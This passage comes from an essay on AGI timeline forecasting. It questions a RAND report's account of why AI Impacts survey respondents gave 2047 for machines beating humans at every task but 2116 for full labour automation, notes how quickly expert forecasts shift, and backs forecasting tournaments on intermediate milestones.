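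Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, compares two results from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report attributes the 69-year gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey told people to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. If machines could do every task better, they could do every job, so the two dates should have been close together. People who give such inconsistent answers about dates may not have a settled view of how AGI will be built either.

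Opinion can also change quickly. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of participants at a 2006 conference thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. A survey from March 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what the same researchers think now.

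Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so no one's calibration on them can be checked. They recommend supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. One useful question would be whether the best model available at the end of 2027 will still have fixed weights after release. Answers to a few dozen such questions would begin to show whose opinions about the route to AGI deserve the most weight.
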